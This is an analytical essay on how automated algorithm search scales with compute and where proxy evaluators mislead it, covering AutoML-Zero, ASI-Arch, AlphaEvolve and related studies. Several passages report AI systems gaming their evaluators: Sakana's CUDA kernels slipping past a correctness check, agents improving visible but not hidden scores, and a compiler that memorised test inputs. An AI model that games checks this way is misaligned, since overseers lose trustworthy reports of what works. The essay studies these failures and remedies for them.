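Suppose a search draws N candidates independently, scores each one correctly and keeps the best. If a candidate's quality is the sum of many small effects, quality roughly follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The best of 100 candidates is then, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, where the standard deviation measures how widely candidates vary. Going from 100 to 1,000 candidates adds about 0.7 standard deviations, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds about 0.6.

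In a heavy-tailed distribution, outstanding candidates are rare, but not extremely rare. With a tail exponent of 3, the chance of exceeding a high level x is proportional to 1/x³, so a candidate twice as good is eight times as rare. Ten times as many draws therefore multiply the best result by the cube root of ten, about 2.2, regardless of how many draws came before. Quality may instead have a ceiling, as accuracy does.

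| Candidates tested | Normal: best, in standard deviations above the mean | Heavy tail, exponent 3: best, relative to the best of 100 | Evenly spread below a ceiling: share of the range still to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 0.01% |

The shape of the tail determines whether the search saturates, because it sets how quickly better candidates become rare. Under the normal curve, about one candidate in 44 lies more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, about one in 32,000 more than 4, and about one in 1.6 quadrillion more than 8. Under the heavy tail, each time the quality threshold doubles, candidates above it become eight times rarer.

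Researchers can rarely tell whether the tail is heavy, because they learn almost nothing from a thousand tests about candidates that turn up once in a million. The history of language models offers some evidence of a heavy tail, since the move to transformers gained far more than the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested. But people found those changes by reasoning as well as trial, so the sizes of the gains are a poor guide to what random draws would produce.

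The tail also affects how much one discovery helps the next search. If a new method halves the compute needed for training, the next search can run 2,000 tests instead of 1,000. With normal tails, the expected best result rises only from 3.24 to 3.43 standard deviations above the mean. With the heavy tail, it rises by 26%. Better proposals can help far more than extra tests. With normal tails, a searcher whose proposals vary twice as widely around the same mean can expect as good a best result from 100 candidates as the original searcher would get from about two million.

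### Building on earlier winners

The table assumes that the search starts afresh with every candidate. Suppose a good algorithm needs two parts, and a random change supplies each part with a probability of one in 10,000. A search that starts afresh each time needs about 100 million attempts to get both parts at once, while one that keeps the first part as it looks for the second needs about 20,000. This saving depends on the first part improving the score by itself, because the score determines what the search keeps.

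A search can get further with the same number of candidates if it builds on its best result so far. The best of 10,000 candidates drawn at once is about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the search instead draws them in 100 rounds of 100 and starts each round from the last winner. If the spread of changes around each winner stays the same, it climbs 250 standard deviations. That assumption is very optimistic, because changes to a good algorithm mostly make it worse. If the spread shrinks by a tenth each round, the total gain never exceeds 25 standard deviations, however many rounds the search runs, though this is still far more than it gains from independent draws.

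AutoML-Zero gives the clearest evidence for the value of stepping stones. On the easiest problem, Real and colleagues found one acceptable program in ten million, so a random search of a million programs has about a 10% chance of success, and a search of 100 million is almost certain to succeed. Evolution did five times better on that problem, which is probably an underestimate because the researchers counted at most one success per evolutionary run of 10,000 programs. Its advantage grew on harder problems. When a small neural network generated the data, evolution still found solutions, while random search found none.

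Without the simplifications used in that comparison, good programs for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹². Real and colleagues attribute evolution's success to intermediate discoveries it can build on. Their experiments show how evolution's advantage changes with task difficulty, but the problems were too small to show how much a larger search would improve an algorithm that people already use.

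Neural architecture search mostly shows what more compute adds when there is little room left to improve. In NASBench-101, the best of 2,000 random networks came within about half a percentage point of the accuracy of the best network in the collection. Testing the whole collection, about 210 times as many networks, would therefore add only that half point.

DiscoRL adjusts a single learning rule by gradient descent instead of picking the best of many, so more compute gives it more adjustments, based on more experience. Oh and colleagues report that the rule improves as they increase the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and the total experience. Gaspard notes that Disco57 reached its best reported form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34 billion in total. Disco103 was stronger, but it also learned from a wider variety of environments, so comparing the two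 does not show how much ten times the compute would help by itself. Gaspard's own reconstruction used about 150 times fewer steps than Disco57, but its agents received short lists of numbers instead of images, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of compute either.

### Budget curves for language-model search

The most detailed budget curves come from searches in which a language model writes the candidates. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three such search strategies on five optimization tasks. They ran each strategy 40 times on each task, with 200 proposals per run, and recorded every score. They could then calculate the expected best result for any number of runs up to 40, at any length up to 200 proposals.

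The returns varied widely by task. With a strategy called EvoX, going from one full run to 40 raised the expected score by 53% on a task of planning data transfers and by 19% on a geometry puzzle about placing points in a triangle. On a task of scheduling language-model servers, the same increase raised the expected score only from 26.254 to 26.256. The tasks use different scales, so the percentages are not strictly comparable, but the last gain is negligible. With 32 runs to choose from, EvoX gained nothing on the scheduling task from continuing any run past 60 proposals.

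A larger budget also changed which strategy looked best. On the transfer task, EvoX came last of the three strategies with one run and first with 40 runs. Researchers who compare methods at a single budget, as is common, may therefore pick the wrong one for a larger budget.

One curve did look heavy-tailed. On a task of scheduling database transactions, the expected best score of a strategy called AdaEvolve rose more than fourfold as the number of runs increased from one to 40, but the winning program had exploited a flaw in the evaluator. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) likewise had to discard a fivefold headline result after re-running the programs. Sudden jumps at high budgets should be checked before they are treated as returns to compute.

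It is unclear how much these searches build on earlier winners, as they are designed to do. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compares elaborate evolutionary systems with two simple methods, one of which repeatedly asks the language model for independent solutions. At equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat an elaborate system in all four domains tested. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) suggests a reason. About 30% of the lines of code the searches added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier, and this share grew over time in 118 of 121 runs. The winning programs also had short ancestries, so most of the budget went to branches that contributed nothing to them.

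In other tests, building on the best earlier proposals works better than sampling independently. In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which concerns programs for controlling mobile networks, repeated prompting gained little after the first few of its 64 proposals, while evolution with the same model kept improving. Perhaps independent sampling does well when the model can write a near-best solution in one attempt, and building on earlier proposals helps when it cannot. The four-domain comparison and the network experiment differ in too many other ways for comparing them to test this explanation.

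Changing the search method can help once more compute brings little improvement. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) reports that a language model quickly reached a strong network design and then stopped improving. With the same budget, turning that design into a search space for conventional architecture search did better than asking the model for more designs. The gain was statistically significant on three of the six tasks that the researchers repeated.

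### ASI-Arch and its scaling law

In *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) made the boldest claim about returns to compute, that they had found the "first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery itself". Their system, ASI-Arch, searched for better forms of linear attention, a family of substitutes for the transformer's standard attention. The computation linear attention needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, while standard attention's grows with the square of the length.

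ASI-Arch started from a hand-designed network called DeltaNet. In each round, a language model modified one of the ten best designs so far, using four other designs as examples and a summary of earlier results and published research. The system then trained the new network, fixing coding errors along the way. The score gave equal weight to the network's loss, its benchmark results and another language model's rating of the design.

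The search tested 1,773 networks of about 20 million parameters, and 1,350 of them beat DeltaNet on both loss and benchmarks. The team then trained about 400 at a nominal 340 million parameters and counted 106 as state of the art. The number of state-of-the-art networks grew almost linearly with the GPU-hours used, and the team proposes this relationship as a scaling law.

The best-of-N model predicts that the number of winners will rise in a straight line with the number of candidates tested, even if the candidates are independent guesses. If a candidate wins by scoring more than one standard deviation above the mean, and 16% do, then 100 tests produce 16 winners and 10,000 produce about 1,600. Over the same range, the best candidate improves only from 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. Counting winners above a fixed bar therefore can't show whether a search is avoiding diminishing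 returns.

The average loss and benchmark score of the 50 best networks also kept improving during the search, which is more relevant. But the top 50 of a growing pool would improve even if the networks were sampled at random. A control run in which the same language model proposed changes to DeltaNet without seeing earlier results would help show whether the improvement came from using those results or only from sampling more networks. Liu, Nan and colleagues did not isolate the contribution of each part of their system, because the experiments took so much compute.

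Sceptical readers online suspected that the winners were lucky draws among networks of similar quality. The losses are evidence against pure luck. If the winners were just the lucky half of a group centred on the baseline, many would have barely beaten it, but most have losses 0.03 to 0.08 lower than Gated DeltaNet, a stronger hand-designed baseline.

A more serious worry is that most candidates were larger than DeltaNet, with a reported 400 to 600 million parameters compared with its 340 million. The team removed designs with excessive parameter counts before the larger tests, but some of the advantage may still come from size. The team also didn't compare the designs' speed, even though speed is the main reason to use linear attention.

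In the final test, the five chosen networks averaged 48.2% to 48.5% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 47.8% for the best hand-designed network. Human researchers regularly publish modest improvements like these. The results show that the system can do useful incremental work, which is much less than the paper's title claims.

### How far the curves reach

None of these curves is a sound basis for predicting what a search for learning algorithms would find with a thousand times more compute. AutoML-Zero covers the widest range of difficulty, but on toy problems. The curves from Oved and colleagues measure quality over budgets from one proposal to 8,000, which might justify extending them by another factor of ten on the same tasks. But those tasks are scheduling, data transfer and geometry, where testing a candidate takes far less compute than testing a training method. ASI-Arch tested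 real network designs, but its line shows the number of winning designs rather than their quality.

More experiments do not guarantee a more reliable estimate of the rate of improvement. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) fits rates of improvement to 10,469 experiments that language-model agents ran, mainly on detecting vehicle collisions. But it measures these rates on only one task, and three bugs silently gave about 8,975 of the experiments the wrong settings before people fixed the bugs.

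### The rising price of a test

In all these calculations, N is the number of tests, and a larger compute budget does not necessarily raise it. A search has to test each candidate on a model large enough to show its effect, and that size may grow as the models people care about get larger.

ASI-Arch used about 10,000 GPU-hours for 1,773 tests at 20 million parameters, or 5.6 GPU-hours each, and another 10,000 for about 400 tests at the larger size, or 25 GPU-hours each. Tests at both sizes used the same amount of text. The compute per test rose less than the 17-fold difference in size would suggest, probably because very small networks leave much of a GPU idle.

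Developers normally train larger models on more text as well, which makes the increase much steeper. Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used 16 language-model agents to search with networks of 150 million parameters, trained on about 15 billion tokens (pieces of text). They then retrained the best design at 1.3 billion parameters on about 100 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the two tests compare as follows:

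small test: 6 × (1.5 × 10⁸) × (1.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations  
large test: 6 × (1.3 × 10⁹) × (1.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁰ operations

One large test uses as much compute as 58 small ones, so 7.8 × 10²² operations are enough for 100 large tests or about 5,800 small ones. In the normal model, choosing the large tests lowers the expected best result from 3.7 standard deviations to 2.5. With the heavy tail, it lowers the best result by a factor of almost four. The team's search was limited to 80 rounds. Even if every round had ended in a full test, the compute for all 80 would have been enough for only one test at the larger size.

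Under the Chinchilla rule, which increases data in step with model size, a model ten times as large needs a hundred times the training compute. Suppose a company uses as much compute for testing candidates as for its final training run, and each test needs 1% of that run's compute. The company can run 100 tests, however large the final run is. It can run more only if small tests remain informative as the final model gets bigger.

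Gains found in small models sometimes hold in larger ones. The winning design from the search by Liu, An and colleagues beat its hand-designed starting point in every category of evaluation at the larger size. But the results for ASI-Arch show that small-scale tests can understate or overstate a design's advantage. Gated DeltaNet's loss was only 0.007 lower than DeltaNet's at 20 million parameters, a difference easily mistaken for noise, but 0.029 lower at 340 million. ContentSharpRouter, one of ASI-Arch's five finalists, led Gated DeltaNet by 0.255 at the small size but by only 0.054 at the large one.

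*ArchSpace* (2026), a public platform for recording and reviewing architecture research, addresses this problem by training each candidate at several small sizes and extending the trend in its loss to a larger one. It describes the practice as common in industry. Testing a candidate at 0.1%, 0.3% and 1% of the final compute takes 1.4% in total, compared with 1% for the largest test alone. A search with a fixed compute budget therefore tests about 29% fewer candidates, but it learns how each one's advantage changes with size. The extrapolation can still be badly wrong, because a small error in the slope has a larger effect the further the trend is extended. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of total progress was so uncertain for the same reason.

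## What goes wrong when a search optimises a stand-in for what matters?

The best-of-N figures are for a search in which every score is correct. In practice, the scores come from a proxy, so a search that keeps the highest scorer favours candidates that the proxy overrates as well as candidates that are good. Random errors in the proxy reduce the gain by a predictable amount. Systematic errors are worse. They favour the same wrong candidates every time, so a longer search can end with a worse algorithm.

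### The price of an imperfect proxy

Suppose that proxy score and true quality are jointly normal: each follows a bell curve, and a straight line describes the relation between them. Measure both in standard deviations above their means, and let ρ be their correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. A candidate with a proxy score of p then has an expected true quality of ρ·p, so for the winner of a search:

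expected true gain = ρ × expected proxy gain

With ρ = 0.5, the best of 10,000 candidates scores about 3.9 on the proxy, but its true quality is only about 1.9. If a better test, with ρ = 0.9, takes 100 times as much compute, the same amount of compute can test only 100 candidates. The best of these scores only 2.5, but its true quality is about 2.3. The second search finds a better algorithm with a hundredth as many candidates, and the first would need about 180,000 candidates to match it.

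Repeating a proxy test helps if its errors are random. If independent noise is the only reason that ρ is 0.5, averaging 13 runs of the test raises ρ to 0.9. A search that tested 100 candidates 13 times each, for 1,300 runs in total, could then beat the search that tested 10,000 candidates once each. But repetition doesn't reduce an error that recurs in every run, such as overrating a method that works in small models but fails in large ones.

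### Poor rankings under weight sharing

The shared weights that made neural architecture search practical are a compromise among all the networks that use them. A network's score therefore depends partly on how well it works with those weights, which may be a poor predictor of how well it performs after its own training.

*FairNAS* (2019) and other work on the problem use Kendall's τ to measure the damage. It is the number of pairs of networks that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0 and reversed ones −1.

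| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| DARTS, first-order version: search against final training | 0.16 | 58% |
| DARTS, second-order version: search against final training | −0.29 | 36% |
| Incomplete separate training against full training | 0.474 | 74% |
| The same shared weights, a tenth of a pass through the data apart | 0.547 | 77% |

The DARTS figures come from *SGAS* (2019). Chance would order 50% of the pairs correctly, so the second-order version did worse than chance in that comparison. The last row comes from *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), which scored 10,000 networks with one set of shared weights, trained the weights for 12 more steps and scored the networks again. Nearly a quarter of the pairs changed places, although the networks themselves were the same. In *Deeper Insights into Weight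 Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the network ranked first using shared weights was typically only about the 15th to 19th best.

Training each network separately but briefly is safer, but it can still rank the networks wrongly. Li and Talwalkar tracked four architectures over as many as 3,600 passes through the data. One ranked second at an early check but last at the end, and the order was still wrong after 300 passes.

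Some proxies rank candidates well. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) compares how networks that label each part of a picture rank after short and longer training. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.904 for 20 random architectures and 0.734 for 20 chosen by a trained controller. With so few networks the difference could be chance, but there is good reason to expect a lower correlation for the controller's choices. They are all fairly good, so they differ less from one another, and the same amount of noise disturbs their order more. A proxy that looks reliable on random candidates may be much less reliable when the search chooses among its finalists.

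### Short tests favour small steps

Designers usually judge a learned optimizer after far fewer steps than real training takes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this systematically favours learning rates that are too small.

A search that judges learning rates by a short test can pick the worse one. Suppose a network's loss has a steep part and a shallow part, each starting at 0.5, and that noise in the training data affects only the steep part. With a learning rate of 1, the noise keeps the steep part at 0.5, while the shallow part shrinks by about 2% per step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the steep part soon falls to about 0.03, but the shallow part shrinks by only 0.2% per step. After 10 steps the total loss is 0.91 with the large rate and 0.57 with the small one, so a ten-step test picks the small rate. But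 if training runs for 320 steps and the large rate is cut to 0.1 for the last 20, the total falls to about 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the rate that was small throughout. The large rate had made most of the useful progress, but noise kept the total loss high until the rate was cut.

Wu and colleagues worked through a version with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. Choosing the best learning rate for each next step led to a final loss of 63.86, while the best schedule they found for the whole run reached 4.25. They then tuned schedules for a small network that reads handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned over 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned over 20,000, although the gap in classification errors was much smaller. The bias occurs only when there is both noise and a mixture of steep and shallow directions, as there nearly always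 is in neural network training.

They also warn that a weak tuning method can stop by accident at a good learning rate, before it reaches the bad one that scores best on the short test. A better tuning method would reach the bad rate and so train worse networks. In the same way, a recursively self-improving system can get worse if it upgrades its search method but keeps the same evaluator.

Short tests can still find improvements that last. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, had language-model agents modify a small language model's training program in ten-minute runs, with nine different efficiency targets. They gave the collected findings to a further search for model quality and trained the resulting model for an hour. Its final loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program at equal compute. This shows that the ten-minute tests were informative enough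 to build on for a run six times as long, but not how many of the findings would have held up unaided, because the further search could select and modify them.

### Overfitting to the search tasks

A search can also overfit to the particular examples used to score its candidates. Zoph and Le scored 12,800 networks on the same 5,000 pictures. If a network's true accuracy is 95%, its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 0.3 percentage points, depending on which pictures are in the test. If all 12,800 networks were equally good and made independent errors, the top scorer would look about 1.2 points better than it was. Real networks fail on many of the same pictures, which makes the effect smaller, but even a smaller effect could matter because researchers in this field were competing for tenths of a point.

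The algorithm itself can also overfit the search tasks. For example, AutoML-Zero's programs tied the learning rate to a vector length that suited only those tasks.

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the problem across thousands of searches by language-model agents. The agents saw one set of evaluations, and the researchers kept another hidden. On KernelBench, which asks for faster GPU programs, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score without improving the hidden one. On ALE-Bench, which consists of programming-contest problems, the figure was 46.8%. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Researchers call it reward hacking when the measured score improves but what it stands for does not. The term covers ordinary overfitting as well as programs that trick the evaluator, and in both cases the search keeps a change that has no value outside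 the test.

### Gains that shrink or reverse at larger scale

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* shows that a real improvement can shrink as models grow. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and SOAP, trained a language model with 0.1 billion parameters about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. A search that tested only the smaller model would have picked good optimizers but overestimated their speedup on the larger one, at 40% instead of 10%. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. Muon led at the lower ratios of data to parameters, but SOAP and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla ratio.

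Other choices help in one setting and hurt in another. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first designed networks with 5.8 million parameters for CIFAR-10, then networks with 22 million for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of picture instead of ten. Mixup, a technique that trains on blends of two pictures, lowered accuracy by 0.68 points in the first phase and raised it by 0.77 in the second. The change in the number of classes may explain this reversal better than the change in network size. The agent carried its old settings into the second phase and rechecked them only after a person prompted it.

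The ranking of candidates can also hold fairly well when model size changes. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) chose training data with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and retested seven of the selections on a 7-billion-parameter one. The original winner came second on the larger model, 0.02 points behind. But the gaps changed a lot. One selection trailed the winner by 5.9 points on the small model and by only 0.14 on the large one.

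### Would a small-scale search have missed the transformer?

One objection to automated search is that it may miss the most valuable ideas if it scores small models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with scale.

The transformer is a poor example of this. Even in the small runs by Gundlach and colleagues, its 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM was far larger than the gains from AdamW (1.67-fold) or SwiGLU (1.17-fold). A search has to rank the right candidate first, which doesn't require predicting how large the final gain will be.

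The size of the test still matters. On Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. If that trend is extended downward from the point where the advantage was measured at 7.9-fold, the advantage disappears at about 200 times less compute. The extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that a search with small enough tests would have found no advantage in the transformer. AutoML-Zero's tests were far too small for such a comparison to be informative.

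The objection is stronger for ideas that start out behind. If a method's gain over the LSTM started ten times smaller than the transformer's but grew as fast, the method would need more compute than the LSTM in the small test, and the search would discard it. Yet at the scale where the transformer's gain reaches 352, this method's gain would be 35. Nobody knows how many such methods exist, and we can't estimate the number from the historical record, because people also try ideas on small models first and rarely publish the ones that lose.

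More compute could in principle solve this problem, since a large enough test would reveal the gain. In *Beyond Fixed Representations*, Cao and Yang (2026) describe a harder problem, which they call the verifier gap. The value of a new concept may appear only after other people have built on it, and no current test can measure that. They argue from the history of science rather than from an experiment, but they identify a kind of discovery that larger test runs alone would not reward.

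### Programs that exploit the evaluator

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models rewrite GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a neural network's arithmetic. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company later acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user discovered this by examining some of the published kernels.

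*EvoEngineer* (2025) reports a retest of the kernels Sakana released, in which the median speedup over PyTorch, the standard software, fell from 1.13 to 0.82 (a slowdown) and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The comparison is imprecise because the original figures came from scripts that Sakana had not released. Repeating the search with the flaw fixed gave a median speedup of 1.10, so the method worked, but the typical gain was about 10%.

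In a revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Sakana's own researchers (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found more problems in KernelBench. Their average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times after they removed tasks with loopholes. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times.

The earlier rule that the true gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy gain fails when candidates can exploit the evaluator, because exploits are most common among the highest scores. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits the evaluator. These candidates have no real value but outscore all the others, which the evaluator scores perfectly.

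| Candidates tested | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected true gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Almost 0 |

Once a search starts exploiting flaws in the stand-in, more search makes the result worse. A person would notice a hundredfold speedup and investigate, which limits the harm, but an exploit worth 10% could easily pass for an ordinary improvement.

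### Remedies and their costs

Testing in stages produces the largest gain for a given amount of compute. In the first example, 10,000 low-compute tests produced a true gain of 1.9 standard deviations, and 100 accurate ones produced 2.3. If the search instead uses half of the same compute for low-compute tests of 5,000 candidates and half for accurate tests of the best 50, the expected true gain is about 3.1, assuming the two tests make independent errors. The search that produced Lion used several such stages. The method fails if the first test is biased, because later stages can't recover candidates that have already been discarded.

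Hidden tests protect against overfitting and some exploits. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, for example, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents work with visible scores but choose among the agents using hidden ones. Researchers have to set aside data for hidden tests, which become less reliable with use. Each time a search uses the hidden score to decide what to keep, it fits that score a little more closely, so a long search needs a final test that it has not used before.

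Better test code also helps. Lange and colleagues ran each kernel on varied inputs and used language models to screen candidates before trying them on a GPU, where compiling one kernel takes at least a minute. The three screening models were right 73% to 82% of the time on sets of 30 kernels, which is accurate enough to help decide what to test first but not to replace the test.

Fitting trends across several model sizes addresses scale most directly. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers* used four sizes and four ratios of data to parameters. It tuned every optimizer's hyperparameters in six setups with up to half a billion parameters, then used trends in the best values to choose those for 1.2 billion. The tuning took a lot of compute but was justified, because changing AdamW's learning rate alone in a widely copied recipe for a 0.1-billion-parameter model made training up to twice as fast.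 Many new optimizers had claimed gains over AdamW no larger than that. The study also compared models only at the end of training, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls. A search that stopped weak candidates early would save compute but could discard some that would have finished ahead.

People still catch errors that automatic checks miss, as in the Sakana case. Review takes skilled people's time, and nobody can read 10,000 candidates, but usually only the few finalists and any suspicious jumps in score need review. Asking the agents to review their own work is less dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it brought no consistent improvement on ALE-Bench and made the problem worse in some settings.

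### Do better models make evaluators more reliable?

A better model can write more honest solutions and check other programs more carefully, but it can also find flaws that a weaker one would miss. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the balance between these effects. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden results, but none closed the gap.

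This is encouraging, but the smaller gaps may mean that stronger models write better software, without showing that they are less inclined to exploit a test when a task is too hard for them. If a program fails when its features interact, the measure counts it as reward hacking, even though the model may simply have lacked the skill to write it correctly. SpecBench did record at least one deliberate exploit, a supposed compiler that had memorised the test inputs.

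But longer tasks tend to widen the gap. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse as the search continued. Developers have so far given better models longer tasks, and if they keep doing so, the gap may not shrink.

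The quality of the evaluator also limits how far a system can improve. In the survey by Chen, Wang and Qu, systems improve most where a formal checker or a working test can verify the result, and least where a model has to judge its own output. Algorithm search falls between these extremes. A model's loss on unseen text is hard to fake if the candidate cannot change the code that measures it, but the language-model rating that made up a third of ASI-Arch's score is much easier to inflate. Better models can repair test code and spot suspicious results, but they can't make a ten-minute run equivalent to a three-month one. Confirming gains that depend on scale still means paying for the larger test.

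## What changes when a language model proposes the candidates?

A language-model-guided search replaces fixed random mutations with a model that takes in earlier programs and their scores and writes the next candidate. The model's proposals are good enough that a search can succeed with thousands of candidates, whereas AutoML-Zero evaluated trillions. The model contributes knowledge of good designs and, on some tasks, skill at making small improvements. Changes to the search space have sometimes mattered more than either, and people have made nearly all of those changes.

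### From random edits to written ones

Random edits rarely produce an improvement that needs several changes at once, unless each change raises the score by itself. A model trained on code can write all the changes in one proposal.

Joel Lehman and colleagues measured this difference in *Evolution through Large Models* (2022). They put up to five bugs into a small working program and counted how often a single mutation repaired it. The success rate of random mutations fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none fixed all five. The language model's success rate fell much more gradually. The researchers then used the model to evolve programs for simulated robots.

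FunSearch (2023), from Google DeepMind, applied the same idea to mathematics. It evolved one short Python function at a time, and its best-known result was a large cap set, a collection of points with no three on a line. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Peran, Hobor and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of 140 independent runs found it. At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 25% chance of finding it.

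### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch used millions of model outputs and did not benefit from larger models, according to Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, which describes its successor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines of code at a time and needs only thousands of outputs. The user supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, marks the parts that the system may change, and writes the evaluator. The system then repeats five steps:

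1. It picks one program from its database as the parent and several others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, instructions and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. The language model writes edits, each consisting of a piece of the parent's code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
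5. The new program enters the database with its scores.

Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains a simple network with 79.6% accuracy and the current parent, a small ResNet with three blocks and 86.2% accuracy. The model proposes using six blocks and replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, with the comment that AdamW is generally the better choice. AutoML-Zero could have found such a change only by trial and error, but the language model had learned it from published practice.

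If the database kept only the top scorers, the search could get stuck on variations of a single idea. AlphaEvolve therefore borrows from two older methods. One keeps the best program of each kind, and the other divides the population into "islands" that evolve mostly separately.

The evaluator puts candidates through a series of increasingly hard tests, much like the stages that produced Lion. Because the search needs so few candidates, it can use about 100 compute-hours to test each one. At that rate, testing 5,000 candidates takes 500,000 compute-hours, while testing a million would take 100 million. Needing few candidates is especially important in a search for learning algorithms, where every test is a training run.

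For many mathematical problems, the system evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. Each program receives the best solution so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on it. Early programs tend to make large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialise in refining solutions that are already good.

The best-known result is AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices. It needs 48 multiplications of individual numbers, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method, works for complex numbers and extends to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary gradient-descent program that searches for such methods. One improved version of that program came from 15 mutations, which changed the optimizer, the starting values and the loss function, among other things. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve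 matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Google has also used it on its own computing systems, including the training of Gemini.

### What the ablations tested

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the matrix problem with one part removed or restricted at a time. One version had no evolution, so the model received the same starting program every time. Others left out the background material, stopped the model from revising its own instructions, allowed changes only to the loss function, or used only a small language model. Each version did worse than the full system. The versions without evolution and without background material also did worse on a geometry problem. The researchers ran each setting three times, so the results are better evidence that the parts help than of how much each one helps.

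The small-model test is the most directly relevant to recursive self-improvement. In the search that produced Lion, the mutations were random, so a better network could not have improved them. In AlphaEvolve, a better language model proposes better changes, and some of those changes could help train the next language model. FunSearch did not benefit from larger models, which suggests that a better model proposes better changes only when it has enough code and context to use its abilities.

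These ablations show what evolution adds to a language model. None of them replaced the model with random mutations, so they don't show how much the model itself contributes.

### Simple sampling against elaborate evolution

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* helps show how much of the search procedure around the model is necessary by comparing code evolution with two simpler methods. One samples programs independently. The other works in rounds, adding to each prompt a random selection of the programs that ran successfully in the previous round. Neither method favours high-scoring programs when generating new ones.

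The researchers compared these baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system from Sakana AI, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The table shows four of the nine problems, along with AlphaEvolve's published results.

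| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles in a square (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

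Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems, and sampling in rounds beat a specialised system in six of ten machine-learning competitions. But the researchers' budget allowed only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so luck may have decided some of those comparisons. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the sphere problem also suggests that the methods are not all equal, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance.

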